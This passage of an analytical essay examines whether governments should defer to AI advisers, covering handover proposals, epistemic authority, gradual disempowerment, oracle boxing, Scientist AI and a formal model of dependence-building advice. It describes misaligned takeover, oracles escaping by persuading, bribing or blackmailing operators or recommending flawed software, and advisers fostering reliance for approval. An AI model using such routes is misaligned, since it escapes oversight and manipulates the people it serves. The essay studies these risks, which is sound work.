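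The AI systems could extend the lead by brokering agreements, lobbying governments or giving rivals better safety methods. Greenblatt also mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries, though most governments would presumably want to make that decision themselves. He thinks that systems given a good start and perhaps a month's lead would have a "pretty high chance" of managing the risks, which he tentatively puts at over 90%.

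That figure assumes that deference has begun well, which is the hard part. A later roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen applies similar ideas to a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", even if the company follows the plan. They recommend the plan only for a company with too little time, and expect most companies to do something less reasonable.

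Greenblatt writes that deferring to AI systems in a rush carries huge risks and that a delay for safety work would be highly preferable. He also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its authors recommend, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that alignment is probably solvable but not in three months, and that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. The argument for deferring in a hurry is therefore about what to do if better plans have failed. A company could misuse this argument by helping to create the hurry that it then uses to justify deferring.

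Even a company that accepts the argument may carry it out badly. Greenblatt points out that handing over sounds more frightening than training another, more powerful model, so companies may keep increasing ability while putting off the handover, which he considers the wrong order. The roadmap predicts that many companies will never decide to hand over and will pass the point where people can keep up. Kokotajlo expects companies to trust AI systems too early, while the systems are still dangerous, and to hand over decisions too late. A company might also defer to the systems except when it dislikes their advice. Greenblatt says deference loses some of its value if a company's leaders tell the systems to go as fast as possible.

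### Experts disagree, so whose judgement should the systems copy?

AI safety researchers disagree about nearly every important question on this subject, including how dangerous AI is and whether anyone should be building it. If the best human experts can't settle these questions, it is hard to see how developers could train a system to answer them correctly, or recognise a system that did.

Greenblatt mostly rejects this objection. He names four people whose judgement would probably be good enough: Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares. They disagree enormously, and while Kaplan helps run Anthropic, for example, Soares campaigns against building superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks errors within this range might make the work several times slower, but wouldn't greatly increase the danger if the systems had a moderate amount of time. Experiments would settle some disputes,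 and there would be enough AI labour to pursue several approaches at once. Developers could also train the systems to forecast well and avoid known human biases, and could combine different experts' ways of reasoning in an ensemble. He adds that a team of human researchers would have the same disagreements.

Wei Dai, who has written about how philosophy makes progress, objected to the ensemble in the comments on Greenblatt's essay. He argued that experts don't combine their views with their peers' when deciding what to do. Some help AI companies and others try to hinder them, each acting on their own judgement. If they thought an ensemble was a good idea, they would presumably act differently, and a system built from their views might inherit their reluctance. Greenblatt answered that he had allowed for such biases, but he said the point about companies preferring their own way of reasoning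 was fair and that he would think about it more.

Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe from some project at 5% and a fourth puts it at 95%. The simple average is 27.5%, and few governments would approve a project that risky. If the fourth expert's estimate gets only 1% of the weight, the average falls below 6%. Someone has to choose the weights, and a company that wants to go ahead has a reason to give the fourth expert little weight.

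Greenblatt's reply shows that disagreement is not an objection specific to AI systems, since human researchers would face it too. It is less convincing about how serious a mistake could be. Picking the wrong research method wastes time, but a system that wrongly decides to build its successor may be unable to correct the mistake.

### A moral case for handing over

Greenblatt thinks a company may have to defer to AI systems because time is short. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should want AI systems to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could decide better. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who was a visiting scholar at Forethought and writes about ethics.

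The case for handing decisions to AI systems is that they could surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped human character without any moral aim, but developers can build AI systems to be good, so there may be no clear limit to how honest or compassionate the systems could be. They could also become much better than people at difficult factual and strategic questions, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting most of them in competition. And some threats may develop too fast for any human to respond.

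The argument from virtue has the least support so far. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. That impression comes from how models answer questions in a chat, which is little evidence of how they would use the powers of a state. Bentham's Bulldog grants that the friendliness could be a façade, and would wait for good evidence of alignment before handing decisions to AI systems.

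The essay favours AI systems that keep examining their moral views and change them for good reasons over systems that preserve something close to present human values. Past societies were often badly wrong about whom it was acceptable to enslave or torture, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. People today give almost no thought to the suffering of wild animals, for example, and may one day give as little to the suffering of vast numbers of conscious digital minds.

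Mistakes of this kind could be very harmful, as a dispute about population ethics shows. On the total view, the best population is the one with the most welfare overall. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold. If that threshold is 5, a million people with a welfare of 1 each are a better population than 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each on the total view, but a worse one on the critical-level view.

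| | 1,000 people at 100 | 1,000,000 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Total view** | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Critical-level view** | 95,000 | −4,000,000 |

On the total view, the larger population is ten times as good, while on the critical-level view it is a disaster. A civilisation that filled a galaxy because it accepted the wrong theory could lose nearly everything it had hoped to gain. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a fair compromise between reasonable moral theories would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steers would achieve less than a tenth of that. The argument requires only a large gap, not these exact figures, and some reason to think that AI systems would be better than people at closing it.

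Before people hand over most critical decisions, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI systems to meet six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that they are not scheming, such as consistently good behaviour when they have real chances to misbehave, or research that reveals their motives.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find moral truths, including ones that people don't already accept.
- They remain willing to revise their values and don't try to make their current ones permanent.
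- Their preferences are coherent and stable, and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make, and for most decisions this means far more intelligent than people.
- They have already done well with lower stakes, for example by running a company, and people have spent some time making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

A government could check the last condition, which makes advice a stage on the way to handing over decisions. The condition about philosophy is much harder to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about the relevant theories. They also might not be able to tell an AI system that had reached a true and startling conclusion from one that had gone wrong. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's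 Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, and claims only that success is reasonably likely.

Greenblatt wants AI systems to get through the dangerous period and keep options open, so that people can later decide how to govern the Earth and what to do with the rest of the universe. He thinks building a system that pursues good outcomes directly would be substantially worse because it adds difficulties and risks. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, wants AI systems to make those long-run choices. Greenblatt would hand over to systems with close to the minimum ability required, while Bentham's Bulldog would wait for "immense cognitive superiority" before turning over most decisions.

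However, Greenblatt notes that the systems may still have to make some value judgments, such as whether to do something morally dubious that would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover, or how much persuasion is acceptable when they lobby a government. These decisions could limit people's later options even if people keep the long-run choices for themselves.

### Would people lose their say?

If AI systems make the important decisions, most people's votes no longer count, even if the systems are kind. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already let elected representatives decide for us and don't let children vote, and that democracy may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if most future minds are digital, keeping power in human hands would exclude far more beings than handing it over would. One way to hand over power would therefore be to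 give digital minds political rights and let them gradually become the majority.

The comparison with representatives doesn't work very well, because voters can remove a representative. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to be reversible through some legal process, like a constitutional convention. That would answer much of the objection if people could still use the process years later. But once digital minds are a large majority of voters, humans could no longer vote to take power back. Critics also worry that people would lose influence without any single decision to give it up.

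The argument about digital minds depends on whether such minds could be conscious. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even a small chance that they are matters if there could be billions of them for every human. But this would not mean that AI systems should rule, since people could protect digital minds by law while keeping political power. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would bother, and their past treatment of outsiders gives that doubt some support.

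A better proposal is a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about Earth than about distant galaxies, so they might give up little that they value. But this compromise would leave the ministry's decision with people, because that decision concerns what happens on Earth in the next few years.

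Bentham's Bulldog argues against giving people a veto over AI systems' decisions, since giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess. But we know that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, and moral judgement has no such record of results. A veto would also be well worth having if there were some chance that Carlsen was trying to lose.

Handing decisions to AI systems could also help whoever built them seize power. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project, or a rule that leading models from several companies must agree before a plan goes ahead. The rule would make it harder for one company to slip its own interests into a plan, but it would do less to prevent mistakes the models share.

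A handover might not be permanent. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that well-aligned systems might slow progress within weeks, because they would see how dangerous the pace was and might be better than people at negotiating a halt. They might then hand decisions back, so the essay advises against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. This would suit Greenblatt's aims well, but it depends on the systems being aligned.

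### What the ministry could delegate in eight weeks

People can defer on some tasks and not on others. Greenblatt expects this kind of partial deference to matter well before anyone defers fully. If AI systems are safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people can handle the strategy until later systems are good enough. In the eight-week example, the work might divide like this:

| Task | Partial deference | Greenblatt's full deference | Handover as Bentham's Bulldog proposes |
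|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the company's safety tests | AI system, with staff checking a sample | AI systems | AI systems |
| Judge what the results show about the successors | AI system, and officials adopt its conclusion | AI systems | AI systems |
| Choose between approval, refusal and a trial | Ministers | AI systems | AI systems |
| Decide how to govern society in the long run | People | People | AI systems, perhaps with people keeping control near Earth |

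Under partial deference, the officials take a real risk only on the second task. They can catch a botched test by running it again, but they have no such check on whether the tests were the right ones, or whether good results today will hold for a successor that has not been built. They should adopt the AI system's conclusion on these questions only if they have some reason to think it judges them better than they do, and only if the system is not the applicant's own model.

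Deciding how much risk to accept for faster medical research falls somewhere between the last two tasks. It is a value judgement, so Greenblatt might want people to make it, but AI systems in charge of strategy would have to act on some answer every day and could ask people only occasionally. Ministers could set a limit in advance, such as no approval if the estimated chance of catastrophe is above one in a thousand, but the AI system would still produce the estimate.

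Keeping the final decision makes a ministry only somewhat safer when its ministers can't check the AI's advice. Greenblatt says it isn't clear that AI systems that only advise people on ultimate strategic choices could be notably less aligned or less wise than systems that make those choices themselves. If ministers approve an application because of an assessment they can't check, an adviser with poor judgement could do almost as much harm as one with the power to approve it.

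## The case for keeping human judgement in charge

A minister who approves whatever her adviser recommends keeps the final decision in name only. To keep human judgement in charge, she has to weigh the adviser's conclusion against her own reasons and sometimes overrule it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational when the adviser knows far more than she does. Some political arguments for human control would apply even if she ought to believe everything the adviser told her.

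### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

On the preemption view, an expert's word replaces a layperson's own reasons. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that a legitimate political authority's orders replace the reasons people would otherwise act on. When a police officer waves a driver into a side street, for example, the driver doesn't weigh the signal against her own view of the traffic. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from orders to beliefs. As Jäger (2022) describes the resulting position in *Epistemic Authority*, a layperson should adopt the authority's view and hold it only because the authority does. Jäger and other critics prefer the total evidence view, on which an expert's word may count for a great deal but people should still weigh it along with everything else they know.

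The main argument for preemption is that if an expert reliably gets more answers right than you do, mixing your own opinion into the expert's will usually make the result less accurate. Zagzebski herself considers an awkward case for this view, in which a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. A patient who had set aside all her own reasons would take them. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, answers that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority without knowing any medicine. She might notice that other doctors disagree, that the doctor has contradicted himself, or that his claim implies something false in another field.

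These checks help less with strategic advice. Anyone can see that 4,000 pills is absurd, but a proposal to halt all chip exports for a year might be foolish or brilliant, and a minister can't tell which by how surprising it sounds.

### Why the objections may be stronger for AI

Lange uses "AI preemptionism" to mean the view that a reliable AI system's output should replace its user's own reasons. He grants its special appeal, because some systems are more accurate than human experts and never get tired. But he thinks the standard objections to preemption are also stronger when it is applied to AI.

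One objection to relying on more capable advisers is that experts miss things laypeople know. A patient may know that she stopped taking a drug last month. She would probably mention this to a doctor who looked puzzled, but she may not mention it to a system whose superb record makes it seem to have considered everything already. Lange expects users to drop good reasons based on information the system never received.

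People can also get stuck with a bad authority. Someone in a closed community may still catch its leader in a contradiction. But if an AI adviser also selects the news its users read, it shapes the evidence they need to judge it, and they may never notice.

Finally, people who give up their own reasons may get no other reasons in their place. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered has replaced a chain of medical reasoning with an unexplained conclusion.

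For a government, the most serious of these worries is probably that the adviser lacks information. Officials can often fix this easily by telling the system what they know and asking again, as Lange also suggests. That doesn't work if the information is secret and the adviser belongs to the company they are regulating.

Preemptionists have a good reply to the idea that people should always weigh everything. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited version of preemption based on undercutting defeaters, which are pieces of information that cancel the support some evidence seemed to give. Suppose a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Its appearance is then no longer a reason to think it is red, though it may still be red. Similarly, learning an expert's view typically gives a layperson reason to think that someone better qualified has already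 evaluated the layperson's own evidence. If the minister's adviser has read every document she has read, and reads them better, she counts the same documents twice when she weighs her own reading against its conclusion.

So a lot depends on whether the adviser really has taken account of what the user knows. Lange's own proposal is closer to preemption than its name suggests. He would have users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, and hold back in four situations:

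- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

### What a disagreement is worth

A simple example shows when deference pays. Suppose a user answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an adviser answers 95% correctly. Their errors are independent, so neither is likelier to be wrong when the other is. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

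> adviser right and user wrong: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285
>
> user right and adviser wrong: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035

The chance that the adviser is right when it disagrees with the user is therefore 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.035), or about 89%. Over 1,000 questions, a user who always follows the adviser gets 950 right, and one who always sticks to their own answer gets 700. A user who compromises by tossing a coin at each disagreement gets 825, still 125 fewer than by always following the adviser.

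On both philosophical views, this user should accept the adviser's answer, but the views differ on how confident the user should be. A strict preemptionist would ignore the disagreement and stay 95% sure. On the total evidence view, the user's contrary opinion is weak evidence that the adviser has made a mistake, so confidence falls to 89%. If the adviser has already accounted for everything the user's opinion is based on, their errors aren't independent and 95% is the better figure. The difference would matter to a government that had decided not to act with less than 90% confidence.

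Now suppose the questions are unfamiliar and the adviser's reliability falls to 60%, while the user's stays at 70%. The chance that only the adviser is right is now 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, and the chance that only the user is right is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, so the adviser is right in about 39% of disagreements.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 320 | 460 |
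| Adviser right when they disagree | 285 | 180 |
| User right when they disagree | 35 | 280 |
| Adviser's share of the disagreements | 89% | 39% |

A track record supports deference only on questions like the ones in the record. A user who kept deferring out of habit on unfamiliar questions would get 600 answers right instead of 700, and the adviser might sound as confident as before. Its overall score might not reveal the problem either. If only 50 of 1,000 test questions were unfamiliar, the adviser would still score about 93%.

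However, the example assumes that the user is as reliable on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. If the user's reliability also fell, to 55%, the adviser would be right in 55% of disagreements and deferring would still be slightly better. Ministers have no more experience than their advisers of machines that design their own successors. Although an untested domain is a good reason to trust the adviser less, it gives people no reason to trust themselves more. It is a better reason to choose something reversible, such as a short trial, than to act on a hunch.

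The case against deference also depends on which questions matter most. Suppose the user can't tell which questions are unfamiliar, and so must defer on every question or on none. With the original figures, deferring gets more answers right as long as unfamiliar questions make up less than about 71% of the total. Blanket deference is therefore sensible for routine work, but it becomes dangerous if the few unfamiliar questions are the ones that matter most, which could easily happen in a transition.

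Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify for default deference. Medical imaging programs come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation, work in a narrow domain and let doctors second-guess odd results. He also argues that people need to stay involved to notice when an adviser is working outside its domain, and that specialists who always defer may lose the skill to notice this. This reason for human control does not depend on rights or democracy, but it holds only as long as people can spot errors that the machines miss.

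### Decisions that can't wait for better AI

The political arguments start with timing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the tempting view that people should work on alignment now and leave other problems until later. On this view, a badly misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems.

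MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for more capable AI. Searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI is about to make the search much faster. But other problems will arrive before AI can manage them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The group would then control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

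Some solutions also have to be in place early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and because politicians serve fixed terms, those in office when superintelligence arrives may have been elected before voters had heard of it. Rules can last much longer than anyone intended. The last significant international agreement on outer space has been in force, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

One of these windows stays open only while nobody knows who will win a race to superintelligence. During that time, the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if they win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that both would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. That is plausible if the first fifth provides security and the last fifth only luxuries. But once one side has won, it has no reason to make the promise, and even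 a very wise adviser couldn't recreate the earlier uncertainty.

People also have to decide how their AI advisers should behave. For example, they have to decide whether an adviser should help a politician with any selfish plan or offer only advice that serves the public, and how it should respond if a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. Officials could ask an AI system these questions, but its answers would depend partly on how its developers had already settled them.

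This argument shows that people must make some important decisions early, but not that they will make them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse object to waiting for AI, but they want governments to use its advice as soon as possible, and they think work done now could make useful systems available crucial months earlier.

### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to keep people involved even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can run without them. Workers pay taxes and staff the ministries, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator needs guards. In the United States, around 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

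If AI systems do this work instead, leaders lose a practical reason to look after everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending, so a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI companies supplied that 80% instead, the same strike would threaten only a fifth of its income.

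People could lose influence without anyone choosing that outcome. Greenblatt's point that careful companies fall behind reckless ones also applies to states. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby for laws that let them replace more. Politicians would still pass legislation, but they might ask AI systems what to pass, how to draft it and what the existing law means. An oversight board might need more AI systems to understand what it was overseeing. People could be getting richer throughout, which would make this loss of influence harder to notice.

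History gives some support to the parts of this argument about taxes and armies, but the claim that people would lose power permanently is conjecture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. But chip factories and power grids need a stable society around them, so a society that was falling apart might also stop producing better AI. Voters might also use their remaining power early, for example to secure a share of the profits that later governments would find hard to take away.

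The argument also poses a problem for supporters of human control. If careful oversight is a competitive disadvantage, a country that is alone in insisting on it may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues offer proposals for slowing the process but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

### Who answers for the decision

Some people think humans should make certain decisions however accurate machines become. Pope Leo XIV (2026) took this view in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October. He said that some decisions must never be delegated, naming those that affect human life, freedom and the use of force. In Catholic Culture's English wording (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*), these need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".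 A minister who can't follow her AI adviser's reasoning would find it hard to provide informed oversight.

Leo XIV also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity. Some philosophical accounts of testimony, described by Jäger, support this concern. They hold that telling someone something means vouching for it, so the listener may pass any challenge back to the speaker. These accounts are controversial, but it is hard to see how a system that nobody can sue or dismiss could vouch for anything. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Rico Hauswald's argument that AI can still be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, since users stand to it much as laypeople stand to experts. These claims could both be true, because an adviser might deserve belief even if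 only its maker, or the official who relied on it, could answer for the consequences.

If border police detain a man because an AI system flagged him, he needs someone who can tell him why and, if the system was wrong, release and compensate him. He needs this even if the system makes fewer mistakes than the officers did. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), the pope called for independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get remedies for harm. He considered the lack of institutions to do this the most urgent problem, since many of the ethical principles are already known.

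The obvious objection to this principle is that people will be harmed by human errors that an AI system would have avoided. If the system would wrongly detain half as many travellers as officers do, insisting on human judgement means wrongly detaining twice as many people for the sake of accountability. Anyone who thinks, like Bentham's Bulldog, that democracy is valuable mainly for its results will find that hard to accept. A border agency could avoid some of the conflict by letting the system veto detentions that officers propose, while an officer remains answerable for every detention that goes ahead. But an officer who has to approve 200 cases a day doesn't have time to take real responsibility for each one. The need for that time is one reason supporters of human control often want to slow AI development.

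### Waiting until less must be taken on trust

Slower AI progress would let people learn more about an adviser before they had to rely on it. Suppose officials need six months to find out whether a model's forecasts came true. If developers replace the model every two months, it will be three generations out of date by the time the officials finish scoring it. If developers replace it every two years, the officials can use a model with a known record for eighteen months. Slower progress would also give researchers time to work on better checks. It wouldn't settle the questions that nobody can clearly check, but governments might face fewer of them at once.

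In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. He proposes capping the computing power used to train and run AI, and thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of the riskiest systems would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Developers could still build "Tool AI" that people can control. If humanity later wants something more powerful, Aguirre thinks it should make that choice deliberately and together, after learning how to do it safely.

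This would rule out the company's plan to have AI systems design their successors, but it wouldn't remove the problem of trusting advisers. A model that only answers questions could be very general and intelligent and still count as a tool if it had little autonomy, and a minister might find its reasoning just as hard to check as that of a more autonomous system.

*AI 2040*, the scenario that delays superintelligence by ten years, puts more weight on openness. According to Axios' *First look*, it proposes that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, with companies in several countries progressing gradually instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up the trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. This would help the ministry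 directly, because its staff could examine evidence they now have to take on the company's word. The politics are difficult, but Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

Leo XIV argued that slower progress is acceptable because a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. Most people would probably agree when choosing between two products, but the choice is harder for a government that expects a rival to build the powerful one.

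### When human decisions are slow or poor

Keeping people in charge does harm when they are wrong. In the example above, a user who never deferred on familiar questions would make 300 mistakes in every 1,000 instead of 50. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die before AI finds a treatment. Slow officials can cause harm too, as in Carl Shulman's account of COVID-19.

Human decision-makers also have faults that more time won't fix. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already pass over impartial experts and choose advisers partly for loyalty, ideology and personal acquaintance. If AI research uncovers truths as unsettling as the theory of evolution once was, institutions may ignore them. The particular humans kept in charge may also be the ones trying to seize power.

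Whether human review is worth its cost depends mostly on how good the reviewers are. Suppose 5% of an adviser's recommendations are bad and each bad one would do $1 billion of damage, while each good one is worth $50 million. Officials review them all, catching 40% of the bad ones and wrongly rejecting 10% of the good ones. For each recommendation, on average:

> damage avoided: 0.05 × 0.40 × $1,000 million = $20 million
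>
> benefits lost: 0.95 × 0.10 × $50 million = $4.75 million

The review is worthwhile if the delay costs less than about $15 million. If the damage from a bad recommendation were irreversible and far larger, even a long delay would be justified. But if the officials caught only one bad recommendation in twenty, they would avoid $2.5 million of damage and lose $4.75 million in benefits. Their review would then do more harm than good even if it caused no delay, unless having someone accountable for the decision was worth at least the $2.25 million difference.

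## Does limiting an AI to advice keep people in control?

Limiting what the AI system can do would be an easier protection than reviewing every recommendation. If the ministry's adviser can only write text, nothing happens until an official acts on its advice, and officials are free to ignore it.

### Oracles

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine the idea of an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Making a superintelligent system safe had turned out to be harder than researchers expected, partly because its goals might be flawed. Restricting the system to answers, which researchers call boxing, seemed to offer a way round the problem, because even a system with bad goals can't do much damage if it has no means of acting on them.

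The paper found that even this narrow approach is considerably difficult, because an oracle still affects the world through its answers. A sufficiently capable one might talk its operators into giving it more control, for example by feigning goodwill or by bribing or blackmailing them. It might also give an answer whose side effects help it escape. If the ministry asked how to secure its data centre, the oracle might recommend software with a flaw that it could later exploit, and officials who couldn't find the flaw would install the software.

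### An adviser without goals

An oracle without goals would have no reason to do any of this. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, hopes to build one called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and leave the system almost no way to act except by reporting probabilities.

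Scientist AI would combine a world model, which proposes explanations for what people have observed, with an inference machine, which uses those explanations to estimate how likely an answer is. If the minister asked whether the successors would speed up the company's research fivefold within a year, she might get a probability of 35% and the explanations behind it. Scientist AI would treat each question separately and carry no goals from one to the next, which should make it hard for the system to pursue a plan.

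*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could turn the system back into an agent just by repeatedly asking it what an agent with some goal would do next and having a program carry out each answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a mathematical argument that the predictor itself would be safe. Summing up the approach, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Today's models learn to imitate human writing, and developers then reward them for answers people approve of. Either step could teach a model to pursue goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI would change the training in two ways.

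The training data would separate facts from claims. If a minister said that a dam was safe, the data would record that she said so, and the model would have to estimate whether the dam was safe as part of explaining why she said it. Only things like direct measurements and verified proofs would enter the data as facts.

Training would also ignore what happens after anyone uses an answer, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The model learns from a fixed dataset, and developers can't choose between versions based on which one's forecasts turned out better after release. They may add those outcomes to a later model's data, but only as ordinary observations. A model trained this way could predict that a warning would cause a panic without having learned to prefer panic or calm.

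Their central result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

> chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training might start from are grouped by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

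These figures are illustrative, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind would take many wrong answers that all understate the same danger, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards the disaster. But a dangerous pattern might accompany something training does reward, and the argument has to assume this effect stays small. They also concede that a model could hold beliefs it can't put into words, so its explanations might leave out part of what drives its answers.

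The theorem covers only hidden goals, not unintentional mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger systems that use the predictor to choose actions. For a ministry, unintentional mistakes may be the biggest worry, because there is so little evidence about machines that design their successors. A well-calibrated predictor would at least show its uncertainty, whereas a sycophantic model might sound certain.

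Some forecasts also change what they predict. Suppose a finance ministry asks whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the ministry publishes a forecast of 90%, they probably will, and if it publishes 5%, they probably won't, so either forecast could prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues propose that code separate from the predictor choose between such forecasts, using written criteria that people can audit. Whoever writes those criteria is making policy, even though the predictor has no preference.

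Nobody has built the full system. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but don't give an algorithm for it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. Its announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office and arrange computing power in Canada. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other AI systems, such as Claude,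 and block actions that look too risky. A ministry that needs an AI adviser in 2026 therefore has to use a model whose developers trained it partly on people's approval.

### How reliance grows

Adam Oberman of McGill University and LawZero, who helped write the safety case, has modelled what such an adviser might do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) points out that a person can be free to ignore each answer and still lose control over the course of a long relationship. For example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone. This happens even though the driver's goals haven't changed and the assistant has only given directions.

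In the model, a person makes one choice each round. They follow the advice with probability e, and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. This probability is the reliance level, the share of the person's choices that follow the adviser's recommendation. After each round it changes:

> next e = (1 − d) × e + h × (1 − e)

Here d is how fast dependence fades, and h is how much a message increases it. Flattering messages, for example, might have a high h. If d is zero and every message has an h of 0.01, a person who starts out ignoring the adviser follows it 1% of the time after one round, 1.99% after two and about 10% after ten. The increases shrink because each message affects only the choices the person still makes independently, and fewer of those remain after each round.

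Suppose the adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round, it can give either the most helpful answer, which doesn't increase the user's reliance on it, or a slightly less helpful answer that does. The second answer lowers approval by *c* in that round. But people who already rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, so each unit of reliance raises approval by *a* in every later round.

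Later approval counts for less than immediate approval. The discount factor, g, is the value today of one unit of approval in the next round, so approval two rounds away is worth g², and so on. Added together, one unit in every later round is worth g ÷ (1 − g). If dependence never fades, a dependence-building message therefore earns

> a × h × (1 − e) × g ÷ (1 − g)

and the adviser should send it whenever this is more than c. Starting from no reliance, the message pays if g is above c ÷ (ah + c). It stops paying once e reaches 1 − c(1 − g) ÷ (ahg).

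Oberman works through a case with a = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and g = 0.95, which puts g above its threshold of 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.909. The adviser loses 0.1 by sending its first dependence-building message and gains 0.01 × 19, or 0.19. The gain shrinks as reliance grows, and after 64 rounds, when e is about 0.47, it has fallen to 0.1, the same as the loss. The adviser then goes back to giving the most helpful answers, but the person still follows it almost half the time.

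The result depends heavily on how much the future counts. Only g varies in the table; Oberman's other figures stay the same. The last column is for the case where each session starts with no reliance and approval counts only until the session ends.

| Discount factor g | Reliance level at which building stops | Rounds of building | Longest session with no incentive to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Building never starts | 0 | Any length |
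| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 | 15 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 | 11 rounds |

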